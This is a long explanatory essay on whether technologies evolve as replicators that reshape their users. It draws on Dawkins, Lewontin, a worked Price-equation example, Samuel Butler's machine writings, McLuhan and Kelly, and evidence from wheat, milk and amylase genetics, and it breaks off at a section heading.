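# Could technologies become replicators that shape the people who build them?

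## What it would mean for a technology to be a replicator

A replicator is something that exists in many copies partly because of its own features. Biologists use the word mostly for genes, but a string of writers have applied the same idea to technology since 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines evolve. Broadly, they argue that machines, programs and designs descend from earlier ones, much as organisms do, and that the kinds that become common are those whose features most encourage people to copy them. They also argue that people, who think of themselves as the owners, spend more and more of their time building, feeding, repairing and extending their technology.

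That claim bundles together three statements of very different strength:

1. Technologies change by descent with variation: new models are altered copies of older ones.
2. Some technologies spread because they are good at spreading, and not because they serve people.
3. Technologies that spread in this way also alter people, so that people make more copies of them.

Hardly anyone disputes that technologies descend from one another. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject much of what evolutionary writers conclude about machines, but even they accept that most products are modified from earlier ones, with only occasional designs from scratch. Descent is also compatible with engineers simply improving last year's model because customers want a better one. The disagreement starts with the claim that a technology can spread without serving people. Showing that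 bicycles have ancestors is not evidence that bicycles use their riders.

### Replicators, hosts and lineages

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a wider word than "gene". In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three basic properties: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity is a property of the type, not the individual object. A gene loses half its physical substance each time a cell copies it, but its sequence lasts. Similarly, a typewriter design lasts for decades even though each machine is eventually scrapped.

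The 1982 definition, taken literally, is too broad. It includes a page of random digits on a photocopier, even though nothing about the digits affects how many copies people make. By contrast, readers make more copies of a chain letter because it contains a threat of bad luck for anyone who throws it away. Dawkins called replicators like the chain letter "active", and only active replicators matter to the argument about technology. A more useful definition of a replicator is therefore anything that people or machines copy and whose features affect how many copies they make.

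A replicator can depend on something else to copy it, as genes do. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes a minimal case from the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template for the enzyme to copy. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions a mistaken version multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

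A replicator's host is the person, group or machine whose activity it depends on to multiply. A technology's hosts are mostly people (designers, factory workers, buyers, repairers), though machines can take over some of the copying. Susan Blackmore uses the word "treme" for digital information that machines copy, vary and select.

A lineage is a chain of copies in which later members inherit features from earlier ones. Two bridges that look alike belong to the same lineage if they do so because one engineer studied the other's drawings, but not if they do so only because both engineers had to cross the same kind of river. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, the philosopher Hull (1988) treated scientific ideas as "lineages related by descent", and he meant the phrase "family resemblance" literally.

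Hull also named the thing that interacts with the environment the interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity on which selection acts directly. With kettles, the design is the replicator, and the interactors are the individual kettles in kitchens, which boil quickly or leak. Hull wanted an account of selection general enough to cover the immune system and cultural learning as well as genes, but not so general that it would include balls rolling down a slope.

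A serious objection to using any of this outside biology comes from John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology and former meme enthusiast. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), he argues that culture evolves but contains very few replicators in the strict sense. (A meme is an idea, skill or habit that people pass on by imitation, regarded as a replicator.) Dawkins had offered the backwards baseball cap as an example of a meme, and Wilkins asks how many degrees count as backwards. Unlike genes, which are made of discrete letters, a cap can sit at any angle. He thinks cultural items evolve because people reproduce them, with a great deal of supporting machinery. Most researchers seem to have ended up near this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2022 they had by and large abandoned memetics and moved some of its insights into other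 theories of cultural evolution.

Selection doesn't need exact copies, so the objection about copying fidelity does less damage to the claim about technology than it might seem to. Selection needs heritability, which means that a plot of offspring against parents on some trait slopes upward. Any upward slope is enough, and perfect replication is the special case where the slope is 1. A phone whose successor keeps only half of what made it unusual can still belong to an evolving lineage. The worry about fidelity also applies far more to ploughs than to software, because program files consist of discrete symbols that computers copy almost perfectly.

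### Lewontin's conditions and the missing selector

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's three conditions perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's theory. The conditions are that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change.

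The conditions are deliberately abstract, and bicycles, spreadsheets and breakfast cereals easily meet them. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. He also left open why some variants reproduce more than others. Variants need not compete for anything scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use are under selection as long as one divides faster.

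One might infer that technologies must become selfish, since natural selection so often produces selfish creatures. In the technical sense, a selfish trait is a heritable feature that increases a replicator's own copying while harming its host. The term implies no wish or awareness. Lewontin describes an example in a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, where an abnormal hereditary particle outside the cell nucleus multiplies at the expense of the normal kind. A cell with only the mutant particle dies. The mixture persists because selection among particles, which favours the mutant, is balanced by selection among whole organisms, which favours the normal version.

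Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding satisfies the same three conditions, because dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit it, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, and over many generations this has made many breeds meek and obedient.

The mould and the dog both meet Lewontin's conditions, but they differ in who or what does the selecting. In human-directed selection, also called domestication or the breeder scenario, people decide which variants to copy and by what standard. In blind selection, also called the feral or ecosystem scenario, variants multiply according to how well they persist and spread, without anyone choosing. Biologists usually judge domestication by whether people control reproduction, which makes house cats half-domesticated, since most of them pick their own mates. People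 have also bred vicious dogs on purpose, so human direction doesn't guarantee a pleasant outcome.

Boudry and Friederich add a point about explanation that applies to almost everything anyone has written about self-spreading machines. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them, by growing floppy ears that people can't resist. That isn't exactly false. It just adds nothing, because people's fondness for floppy ears already explains why there are so many spaniels. Talk of selfish replicators explains something mainly when no intelligent chooser is doing the selecting. (This is their ground for resisting the suggestion, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also make, that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits.)

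Most real cases fall somewhere between the breeder and the mould. Darwin described an "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to improve the breed, and markets look similar. Shoppers pick each item by some standard without picking the overall result. Selection in a market is human-directed for the features that shoppers notice and care about. But it is blind for any feature that raises sales in a way shoppers don't notice, or would object to if they did, even though a person made a choice at every sale.

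### The Price equation and a worked example

Can a variant really take over while serving people worse? The geneticist George Price worked out the relevant bookkeeping around 1970. Start with the share $q_i$ of each variant in the population and some measurable property $z_i$, such as its benefit to users. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the next round that descends from variant $i$, and $z_i'$ the average property of those descendants. The change in the population average is then $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$. Add and subtract $\sum q_i' z_i$, and the change falls into two pieces:

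$$\Delta \bar z = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The left-hand sum contains only changes in shares, and the right-hand sum only changes in the property itself. If $w_i$ is the fitness of a variant, meaning the number of copies it leaves per round, then $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar w$, and the same statement takes the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, and most textbooks use:

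$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

A bar and E both mean the average over the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive when variants with more of the property leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. The change in the average equals the part due to some variants leaving more copies than others, plus the part due to everything else. Frank includes every other cause in the right-hand term, even the effect on the property of a lightning strike or a new food source.

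Suppose a gadget comes in two variants. Variant A gives each user a benefit of 10, in whatever units, and multiplies 1.1 times a round. Variant B gives a benefit of 8 and multiplies 1.3 times a round. B starts as 1% of the total, so the average benefit starts at 9.98. Copies are exact, which makes the right-hand term zero. The first round goes like this:

- Average fitness: 0.99 × 1.1 + 0.01 × 1.3 = 1.102
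- Covariance: the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages, or 10.994 − 1.102 × 9.98 = −0.00396
- Change in average benefit: −0.00396 / 1.102 ≈ −0.0036

No survey of users would detect a fall of 0.0036 on a ten-point scale. But the effect grows as B becomes common, because selection changes the two variants' shares fastest when they are evenly mixed.

| Round | Share of B | Average benefit |
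|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.98 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.90 |
| 20 | 22% | 9.56 |
| 30 | 60% | 8.79 |
| 40 | 89% | 8.22 |

This would look healthy to the people in it. If the population starts with 99 copies of A and one of B, then after 30 rounds there are roughly 1,730 copies of A and 2,620 of B. The number of A's has grown more than seventeenfold, and everyone who uses an A still gets the full 10. The average has dropped to about 8.8 only because most of the newcomers have B's.

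Progress can also hide the effect. If engineers improve both variants by 0.02 a round, the right-hand term becomes +0.02. Average benefit then rises for the first eleven rounds before it starts to fall, and by round 30 it is about 9.4, below where it began. So a rising average doesn't rule out selection against users, and checking for it requires separating the two terms.

The equation describes a single round, so extending the table to round 40 requires assuming that both multiplication rates stay constant, but real products run out of customers. The equation also doesn't explain why B multiplies faster. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield criticize it on similar grounds, calling it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology, which fools people into thinking they have built a model. Frank replies that, as far as he knows, he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, and that he meant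 a formal equivalence, like writing the same number in two ways, which can reveal relations that were hard to see before. He is right about the mathematics, but the critics' warning still applies in full to technology, because the example proves only that use can grow while benefit falls, not that any actual machine behaves like B.

### Three plainer explanations

If somebody finds a real pair of products that look like A and B, there are at least three ways to explain them without selfish traits.

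The most obvious explanation is that people choose what serves them, and the investigator has measured benefit badly. Perhaps B costs less, or takes an hour to learn where A takes a month. Then B's users are better off on balance, and B spreads because people sensibly choose it. Much of the history of technology looks like this. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete fiercely for customers and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it.

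Another possibility is lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because others already use it, whether or not it is the best available. A new railway line adopts its neighbours' gauge so that trains can run through, and a superior gauge that did not match the neighbouring track would be useless to it. In a pure case of lock-in, the advantage comes from the number of existing users and not from the design, so a different gauge would have won if it had had the head start. Variants A and B behave differently, since B starts with 1% of the population and overtakes an incumbent with 99%.

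B can also spread through competition between human groups. An army or a company that adopts B may defeat those that stay with A, even if its own soldiers or employees are worse off. B then spreads because the winning groups expand or the losers imitate them. In this case, the host that B serves is the group. The Price equation can help here because, as Frank explains, it can be applied to itself. If whole groups are the units, the selection term compares groups with each other, and the other term contains the changes inside each group, which can be split again in the same way. With good enough data, researchers can tell whether a variant is spreading between groups, within them, or both.

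Selection among replicators and selection among the groups that carry them can favor opposite outcomes. One of Lewontin's examples is a set of genes in house mice that get into more than their fair share of successful sperm. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the gene. In a small population, a sterility gene can spread to every mouse, and the population then dies out, taking the gene with it. So rivalry between groups may explain why a harmful technology spreads, but it can also weed out technologies that harm the groups that adopt them.

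The test for a selfish trait is whether a variant spreads, despite serving its hosts worse than the alternatives, because of a heritable feature that gets it copied. If the users turn out to be better off, ordinary choice explains the spread. If the group gains at its members' expense, competition between groups explains it. If the variant owes its position to a head start, and would lose if it started with a 1% share, the explanation is lock-in. The replicator account is needed only when these explanations fail, and even then someone should be able to identify the feature and, ideally, show that removing it slows the spread.

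The test is worthless if benefit is measured by what people choose, because any technology that spreads would then count as beneficial and none could count as selfish. Benefit has to be measured by something other than adoption, such as health, income, free time, or whether people would pay to be rid of the technology.

A feature that spreads at its users' expense may do so because it benefits the manufacturer. If a printer feature that rejects other firms' ink passes from model to model, it seems to behave like a selfish replicator, although the manufacturer added it on purpose and makes money from it. In that case the manufacturer is using the printer to take advantage of customers, and calling the printer selfish would excuse the manufacturer. A convincing case needs a feature that nobody selected in order to take advantage of others, or one that keeps spreading after the people who selected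 it have come to regret it.

### Five questions to ask of any technology

For a particular technology, the test comes down to five questions.

1. What do people or machines copy? It might be a physical object, a design, a file or a habit of use. Without a definite answer there is no lineage to follow, and no way to count copies.
2. Do variants differ in how far they spread, and do their copies inherit the difference? Here the evidence has to show a feature at work, since luck and early arrival can also make one variant common.
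3. Who selects, and for what? The answer may be a designer, a buyer, a government or nobody at all, and it may differ from one feature of the same machine to the next.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? They might acquire new skills, needs, laws or even genes. A change counts only if it leads to more copies, so the mere fact that a technology has transformed daily life settles nothing.
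5. Could people stop it? Breeders can end a line of dogs by keeping the animals apart. If people could stop copying a technology at a price they would be willing to pay, and carry on because they like it, then it is still domesticated. If most of them want to stop and can't, the next thing to find out is what prevents them, because rival firms, sunk costs and a selfish trait would each call for a different remedy.

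## Samuel Butler's steam engines

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed a letter he had written under the pen name Cellarius, which applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He wasn't the first to connect natural selection with things people build. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, the American botanist Asa Gray had used boats to illustrate natural selection in 1860. In his example, owners alter their boats, the old ones wear out or sink, people choose the best sort for each use, and in time one original boat gives rise to skiffs and sloops. Gray wanted to explain species, while Butler was more interested in what would happen to the people who owned the machines.

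Butler reworked the idea several times. The longest version fills three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has outlawed most machines. Those chapters summarise the "Book of the Machines", a treatise by an imaginary professor that persuaded the inhabitants to ban the machines.

### The argument in four premises

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, as he called the 1863 letter, didn't number his steps, but the argument rests on four premises:

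1. Machines improve much faster than organisms. Butler compares the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, and finds the animal and vegetable kingdoms slow by comparison.
2. People select machines and reproduce them. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals.
3. People already spend their lives tending machines, and more of them do so every day.
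4. This dependence grows until people can't undo it.

Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

The first premise is about right, but we can't tell from the speed of improvement who benefits from it. Deliberate improvement would also be fast, as Butler knew. In a footnote, he discusses the small stub under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. It was once broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it, but it had shrunk into something like a vestigial organ. Butler wrote that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection.

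The second premise counts against the conclusion. If people copy the useful machines and scrap the rest, machines should become better servants, as sheepdogs did. Butler needed a reason why selection for usefulness would make people the servants of machines, and the letter doesn't contain one.

Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler explained how machines improve. Animals improve by struggling with one another, but people do the struggling for machines, and anybody who fails to adopt the good ones and discard the bad ones falls behind his competitors. A professor in the novel regards this as a kind of parasitism, in which machines have preyed on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests".

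The steam engine example is a much better argument. A mill owner who hates steam engines may still have to buy one if a rival mill has one. But the pressure comes from the rival owner. Any equally productive device would put him in the same position, even one with no features that harm its users, so competition between human groups explains the case without a selfish trait.

The fourth premise has a different problem because Butler treats people who can't give up machines the same as people who don't want to. At the end of the letter, he calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. But people who refuse to give up a machine aren't necessarily enslaved to it, just as someone who refuses to throw away his spectacles isn't enslaved to them.

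The professor in *Erewhon* is more careful. He concedes that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out within six weeks, and he recommends destroying only the machines they can do without. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after a long quarrel about whether to save a kind of mangle (a machine for pressing laundry). People in the novel can therefore stop developing machines, but civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

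### Red clover and the bumblebee

An obvious objection is that steam engines don't have offspring, and Butler partly accepted this in 1863. He wrote that machines depend on people "for even the continuance of their species", at least until they develop their own reproductive organs, and joked that people would like nothing more than a fertile union between two steam engines.

The professor in *Erewhon* answers that engineers can be seen as part of the steam engine's reproductive system, just as bumblebees are part of red clover's. Red clover can't set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system.

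The professor says that a complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single individual. Each part has its own specialised breeders, and another department puts the parts together. This is his answer to the possible objection that machines don't make their own kind, since the machine that stamps out thimbles is not itself a thimble. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that Butler also pointed to ant colonies, where reproduction is a specialised job.

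The clover analogy answers the objection, since Spiegelman's RNA needed outside help too. It is weaker as evidence that machines are gaining the upper hand, which becomes clear from what each generation inherits and from whom.

| | Clover and bumblebee | Steam engine and engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What the next generation receives | Genes, inside the seed | A design, by way of drawings, casting patterns and trained workers |
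| Where it comes from | Two parent plants | The people who keep the design, and any rival engine they care to imitate |
| What the helper contributes | Transport, and some choice of which flowers to visit | Transport, choice, and deliberate changes to the design |
| What the helper's successors inherit | Bee genes from bees | Skills, tools and jobs from other engineers |

A bee may favour some flowers over others, but it can't redesign the clover, whereas engineers can redesign a valve overnight, and the new valve doesn't have to be based on the old one. In this respect, engineers are more like plant breeders than bees. The bee also gets nectar from the clover, so even if Butler's analogy were perfect, engineers would be the steam engine's partners rather than its slaves.

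Butler's contemporary Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gives a better example of machines evolving without a human breeder. Around 1867 he described an imaginary machine to a Cambridge discussion club. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his suggestion that it "might make others like itself", with small accidental differences. Marshall also suggested that the machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would keep running longest. This is blind selection, because nobody chooses among the machines. No steam engine ever worked like that, though self-copying programs come closer.

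### Machines as extra limbs

Butler wrote one of the best replies to his own argument, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"). *The Press* published it on 29 July 1865, and Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it. In it, he argues that it is a mistake "to animalise" machines, as an earlier correspondent of the newspaper, Butler himself, had done.

In this essay machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler calls man a "vertebrate machinate mammal", a backboned animal with machines attached. The thing that evolves is therefore the person together with the tools, and there is no rival species to fear. (More recent writers say something similar about people and AI.)

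People still change on this view. Butler guessed that our ancestors came to walk upright because they had carried sticks for millions of years, and he called the people of his own day "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". In *Erewhon* he gives the theory to a second writer, who opposes the professor. This writer's one serious worry is that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that weak people survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body becomes "purely rudimentary". Machines could do this harm as limbs, without having any interests of their own.

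The essay also contains a point that undermines the third premise of the 1863 letter. Butler says that rich and poor differ more in their physical organisation than the so-called races do, because a rich man can attach the power of a thousand horses to his will. He treats this as a joke and calls the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. But if a steam engine is a limb, it is the mill owner's limb, and the stoker who shovels coal into it may well be in bondage, but to the owner rather than the engine.

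Both readings fit nearly everything Butler describes, but they differ over cases where a machine does well and its users do badly. Unlike an arm, an engine can outlast its user and move to another. When a mill fails, its creditors sell the engine to another mill, and a manufacturer can sell one design to fifty competing mills without caring which of them survives. Biologists expect the way a parasite spreads to affect how much harm it does. A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring suffers when it ruins its host, while one that moves between unrelated hosts can often do more damage and still spread. Steam engines moved between unrelated users, so they could have spread even while harming them.

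Finding out whether they took it would require sales figures for competing engine models, and data on the profits, wages and health of the people who used them. The limbs reading predicts that the models that spread were those that served their owners best, and that owners dropped a model when it stopped serving them. Evidence that owners gained while workers lost would not contradict this reading, because it treats the engine as the owner's limb, not the worker's. Support for the rival-species reading would require a model that outsold better alternatives, among owners who were free to choose, because of a feature that did nothing for them. Butler had no such data for either theory.

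### How seriously Butler meant it

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Butler was making fun of Darwin, which upset Butler enough that he wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872. In the letter he calls the idea that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd" and says he first developed it "without a particle of serious meaning". He then put it in the book to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make nonsense plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which, according to the editors' note to the letter, compares the divine government described in the Bible with the principles observable in nature, as part of an argument that God created both.

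In another letter, on 30 May, Butler told Darwin that a new preface would make clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June 1872, Butler denies any wish to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and says he is surprised that no reviewer has spotted the book they were aimed at, which he still declines to name.

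This is strong evidence, though Butler had a motive for playing the idea down, since he admired Darwin and feared he had insulted him. The original letter certainly contains jokes. One reason Butler gives for expecting machines to treat people kindly is that people treat livestock kindly, and that eating meat has added far more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. Readers disagree about how much of the letter is a joke. The web page *darwin among the machines* reports that the historian Lewis Mumford discounted only the closing call to destroy all machines.

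The disclaimers also don't cover the limbs theory. Butler recalled in 1880 that the rival-species view had been more amusing, but that he had believed more in the limbs view. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he writes that the limbs view led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit*, which he considered "quite sound". Some philosophers now take that later work seriously. For example, *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) reviews *Life and Habit* and three of its successors. People who cite Butler as a prophet of machine supremacy are citing the half of his work that he disowned because he thought its analogy was flawed, although a joke can still contain a good argument.

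### McLuhan and Kelly

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan combined the comparisons to bees and limbs in *Understanding Media* (1964). He treats technologies as extensions of the human body and senses, and says that people in turn become "the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are for plants, with wealth as their reward. He also claims that an extension numbs the faculty it extends, so people don't notice what their tools are doing to them. If true, that would help to explain why nobody resists. Researchers could test a modest version by asking heavy users of some device how it affects their sleep or attention, and comparing the answers with measurements. McLuhan's own version is much harder to test, because a user who reports no ill effects might be numb to them.

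Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, went further in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He coined the word "technium" for the interconnected system of technology, and argues that it extends the evolution of life and has wants of its own, by which he means tendencies, such as those towards complexity and diversity, rather than conscious wishes. He adds historical evidence, some of which other people can check. Inventors often reach the same invention independently at about the same time, and Kelly claims that technologies almost never disappear from the whole world. A few confirmed extinctions would count against the second claim. Simultaneous invention is well documented, but it doesn't favour Kelly's account over the plainer explanation that inventors with the same problems and available parts will often find the same solution. The technium itself is harder to test because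 there is only one. It can grow or change direction, but selection can't act on it without rivals.

### Five questions for the steam engine

1. What do people copy? They copy designs, using drawings, patterns and trained workers. The engines themselves are interactors, and valves or boilers can have lineages of their own.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? Yes. James Watt's engine condensed its steam in a separate vessel and burned much less coal than Thomas Newcomen's older type. That gave it an advantage wherever coal was expensive, and later builders could copy the feature. It was also a feature that buyers wanted.
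3. Who selects, and for what? Mostly owners, for cheap and reliable power. They had much less reason to select against smoke or exhausting work, because other people bore those costs.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Here Butler's case is strongest. People trained as engineers, built railways and moved to factory towns. Early engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the mines supplied fuel for more engines, a kind of loop that the motor car would repeat on a larger scale.
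5. Could people stop it? With steam locomotives they largely did. In the twentieth century most railways replaced them with diesel and electric ones, after generations of dependence. The professor in *Erewhon* has a reply ready, which is that machines don't mind people destroying a whole race of them if a better race takes its place. That moves the claim from steam engines to machinery in general, which people really couldn't abandon without mass starvation. But starvation is a good reason to keep machines, and people who keep them for that reason are choosing what serves them.

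## Wheat, milk and the people who depend on them

Farming is a good comparison for claims about machines because researchers can measure how both the farmed species and the farmers changed. Wheat changed genetically once people grew it, and people in farming societies changed genetically over the same few thousand years. If breeding something can change the breeders so that they make more of it, crops and livestock are the most likely places to find the evidence.

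### How wheat lost the ability to scatter its seed

When an ear of wild wheat ripens, the stem running through it snaps at each joint, and the pieces fall to the ground with their grains. In domesticated wheat the joints hold until somebody threshes the ear. Mutations in very few genes are enough to cause this change. In a wild stand, a mutant whose ear stays whole leaves few offspring because little of its seed reaches the soil. But the mutant has the advantage when people cut ripe stalks, carry them home and sow part of the crop, because much of the seed from ears that break apart has fallen before the harvest.

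No farmer had to notice or want this. In 1990 the archaeobotanists Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated from harvesting experiments that the tough-eared mutant could have taken over within 200 years, and perhaps in as few as 20 or 30. The archaeological record shows a much slower change. Charred remains show which type people were growing, because an ear that shatters leaves smooth scars and a threshed one leaves torn scars. Tanno and Willcox, in *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006), found that the tough-eared type increased gradually over more than a thousand years at sites in Syria and Turkey. Later compilations of finds put the whole change at roughly two or three thousand years.

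The strength of selection can be estimated from how long the mutant took to spread. The selection coefficient, $s$, is a variant's proportional advantage in offspring per generation. Wheat has one generation a year and mostly pollinates itself, so the ratio of mutant to non-mutant plants multiplies by about $1+s$ each year. Going from 1% to 99% of the crop multiplies that ratio by 9,801. If that took 3,000 years, $s$ was about 0.003, or three extra offspring per thousand. Hillman and Davies's figure of 200 years would require an $s$ of nearly 0.05.

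Archaeologists still argue about why selection was so weak. Early farmers may have cut the ears before they were ripe, beaten the grain into baskets, or topped up their seed from wild stands. None of this looks like deliberate breeding. Even large grains, the feature most obviously useful to people, may not have come from selection for yield. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ancient grain measurements that attributes the larger grains to competition between seedlings in crowded fields. Grain size also increased independently in different parts of Eurasia, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Special Issue in Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*.

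Whatever the cause, wheat came to depend on people to survive. In 1882 researchers at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, left part of a wheat field unharvested to see what would happen. Within four years weeds had crowded out all but a few stunted wheat plants.

### Milk

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose, after weaning. Most people do too, but some carry a genetic variant that keeps them making it into adulthood, a trait called lactase persistence. Biologists usually describe this as gene-culture coevolution, in which a cultural practice changes the selection on human genes and the genetic change then influences the practice. In the standard story, dairying favoured people who could digest milk, those people relied more on milk, and their reliance favoured the variant further. That would be the kind of human change that helps cows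 replicate.

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) tests this account against pottery residues, ancient DNA and data from living people. It uses 6,899 animal-fat residues from pottery at 554 sites. Milk fat appears across most of Europe from the beginning of farming, when hardly any adults could digest lactose. The earliest known carrier of the gene variant that lets adults digest it lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC.

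The team then built a model in which selection was stronger wherever more of the potsherds contained milk fat. It predicted the variant's history no better than a model with constant selection. But the genetic data were 689 times more probable than under constant selection when selection followed the booms and busts of population, a stand-in for famine, and 284 times more probable when it followed density of settlement, a stand-in for infectious disease. Evershed and colleagues propose that milk gave most adults an upset stomach at worst in good times, but that diarrhoea could kill someone who was already starving or infected.

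Those ratios only compare models with each other, and the stand-ins are rough. The sunlight model also fit better than constant selection, which is consistent with an older theory about vitamin D but may just reflect latitude. Milk fat in a pot doesn't show whether people drank the milk fresh or made it into cheese, which contains much less lactose. But evidence from outside Europe supports the main negative result. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common.

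Evidence from living people matters more for the replicator question. Among about 333,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, 91.9% of those without lactase persistence mainly used dairy milk, compared with about 93% of those with it. The genetic variant for lactase persistence also made no meaningful difference to mortality or number of children. In China, where few adults have the variant, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades.

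So the genetic change hardly affects how much milk people want, at least today, and the feedback half of the loop looks weak. The variant could have mattered more to a Bronze Age herder than to modern Britons, who are well fed and live near supermarkets. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, put more weight on the benefits of milk, linking its calories and protein to greater human growth. If they are right, people had good reason to keep cows whether or not their genes changed.

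### Starch, gluten and germs

Amylase is an enzyme that breaks starch down into sugars, and AMY1 is the gene for the version in saliva. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had between 2 and 20 copies of AMY1 in a worldwide sample of 4,292 genomes. Across 33 populations, those that traditionally farmed had more copies on average than those that fished, hunted or herded. Evidence from 533 ancient West Eurasian genomes shows that versions of the stretch of DNA containing AMY1 with extra amylase genes spread rapidly over the past 12,000 years.

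The highest known amylase gene copy numbers are in the Andes, where people domesticated the potato. Scheer, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid adaptive increase of amylase gene copy number in Indigenous Andeans*, studied 3,723 people from 85 populations. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Potatoes Didn't Just Feed Ancient Indigenous Communities in the Andes*, the 81 Quechua speakers from Peru averaged ten copies, two to four more than any other group. Scheer and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 0.0124 for a version with at least five copies on one chromosome, and date its expansion to around 10,000 years ago, about when people began growing potatoes.

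The increase in copy numbers began several thousand years before Europeans arrived, according to the University at Buffalo (2026), where some of the team work. This counts against a rival explanation, that the population crash after European contact removed more people with low copy numbers.

Farming didn't start this process, though, and eating starch seems to matter more than growing it. Bolognini and colleagues date the first duplication to more than 279,000 years ago. *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* points out that the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who eat starchy tubers, also have many copies. Two ancient genomes from Japan had about nine and ten copies, and *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* concludes that high counts there preceded the spread of rice farming.

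The largest search for recent human evolution covers far more than food. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people, looking for genetic variants whose frequency kept rising or falling more than changes in ancestry could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99%. Selection on traits involving blood, immunity and inflammation was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, plausibly because people had new diets, lived in larger populations and kept animals close by.

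People who had lived on wheat and barley for thousands of years became, on average, slightly worse suited to eating them, which counts against the idea that wheat reshaped its eaters to its own benefit. Over the past 4,000 years, a variant that is the major genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose in frequency from about 0% to 20%. People with two copies are 19 times more susceptible. Most carriers never develop the disease, so the harm may have been small, and Akbari and colleagues think germs drove the increase.

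Lord and colleagues doubt that even the milk and starch cases count as coevolution in the strict sense, which requires each species to evolve in response to the other's evolution. Yoder (2024) observes in *How is it coevolution* that biologists haven't measured such two-way selection even in many textbook pairs, including lice and their hosts.

### Worse health, more children

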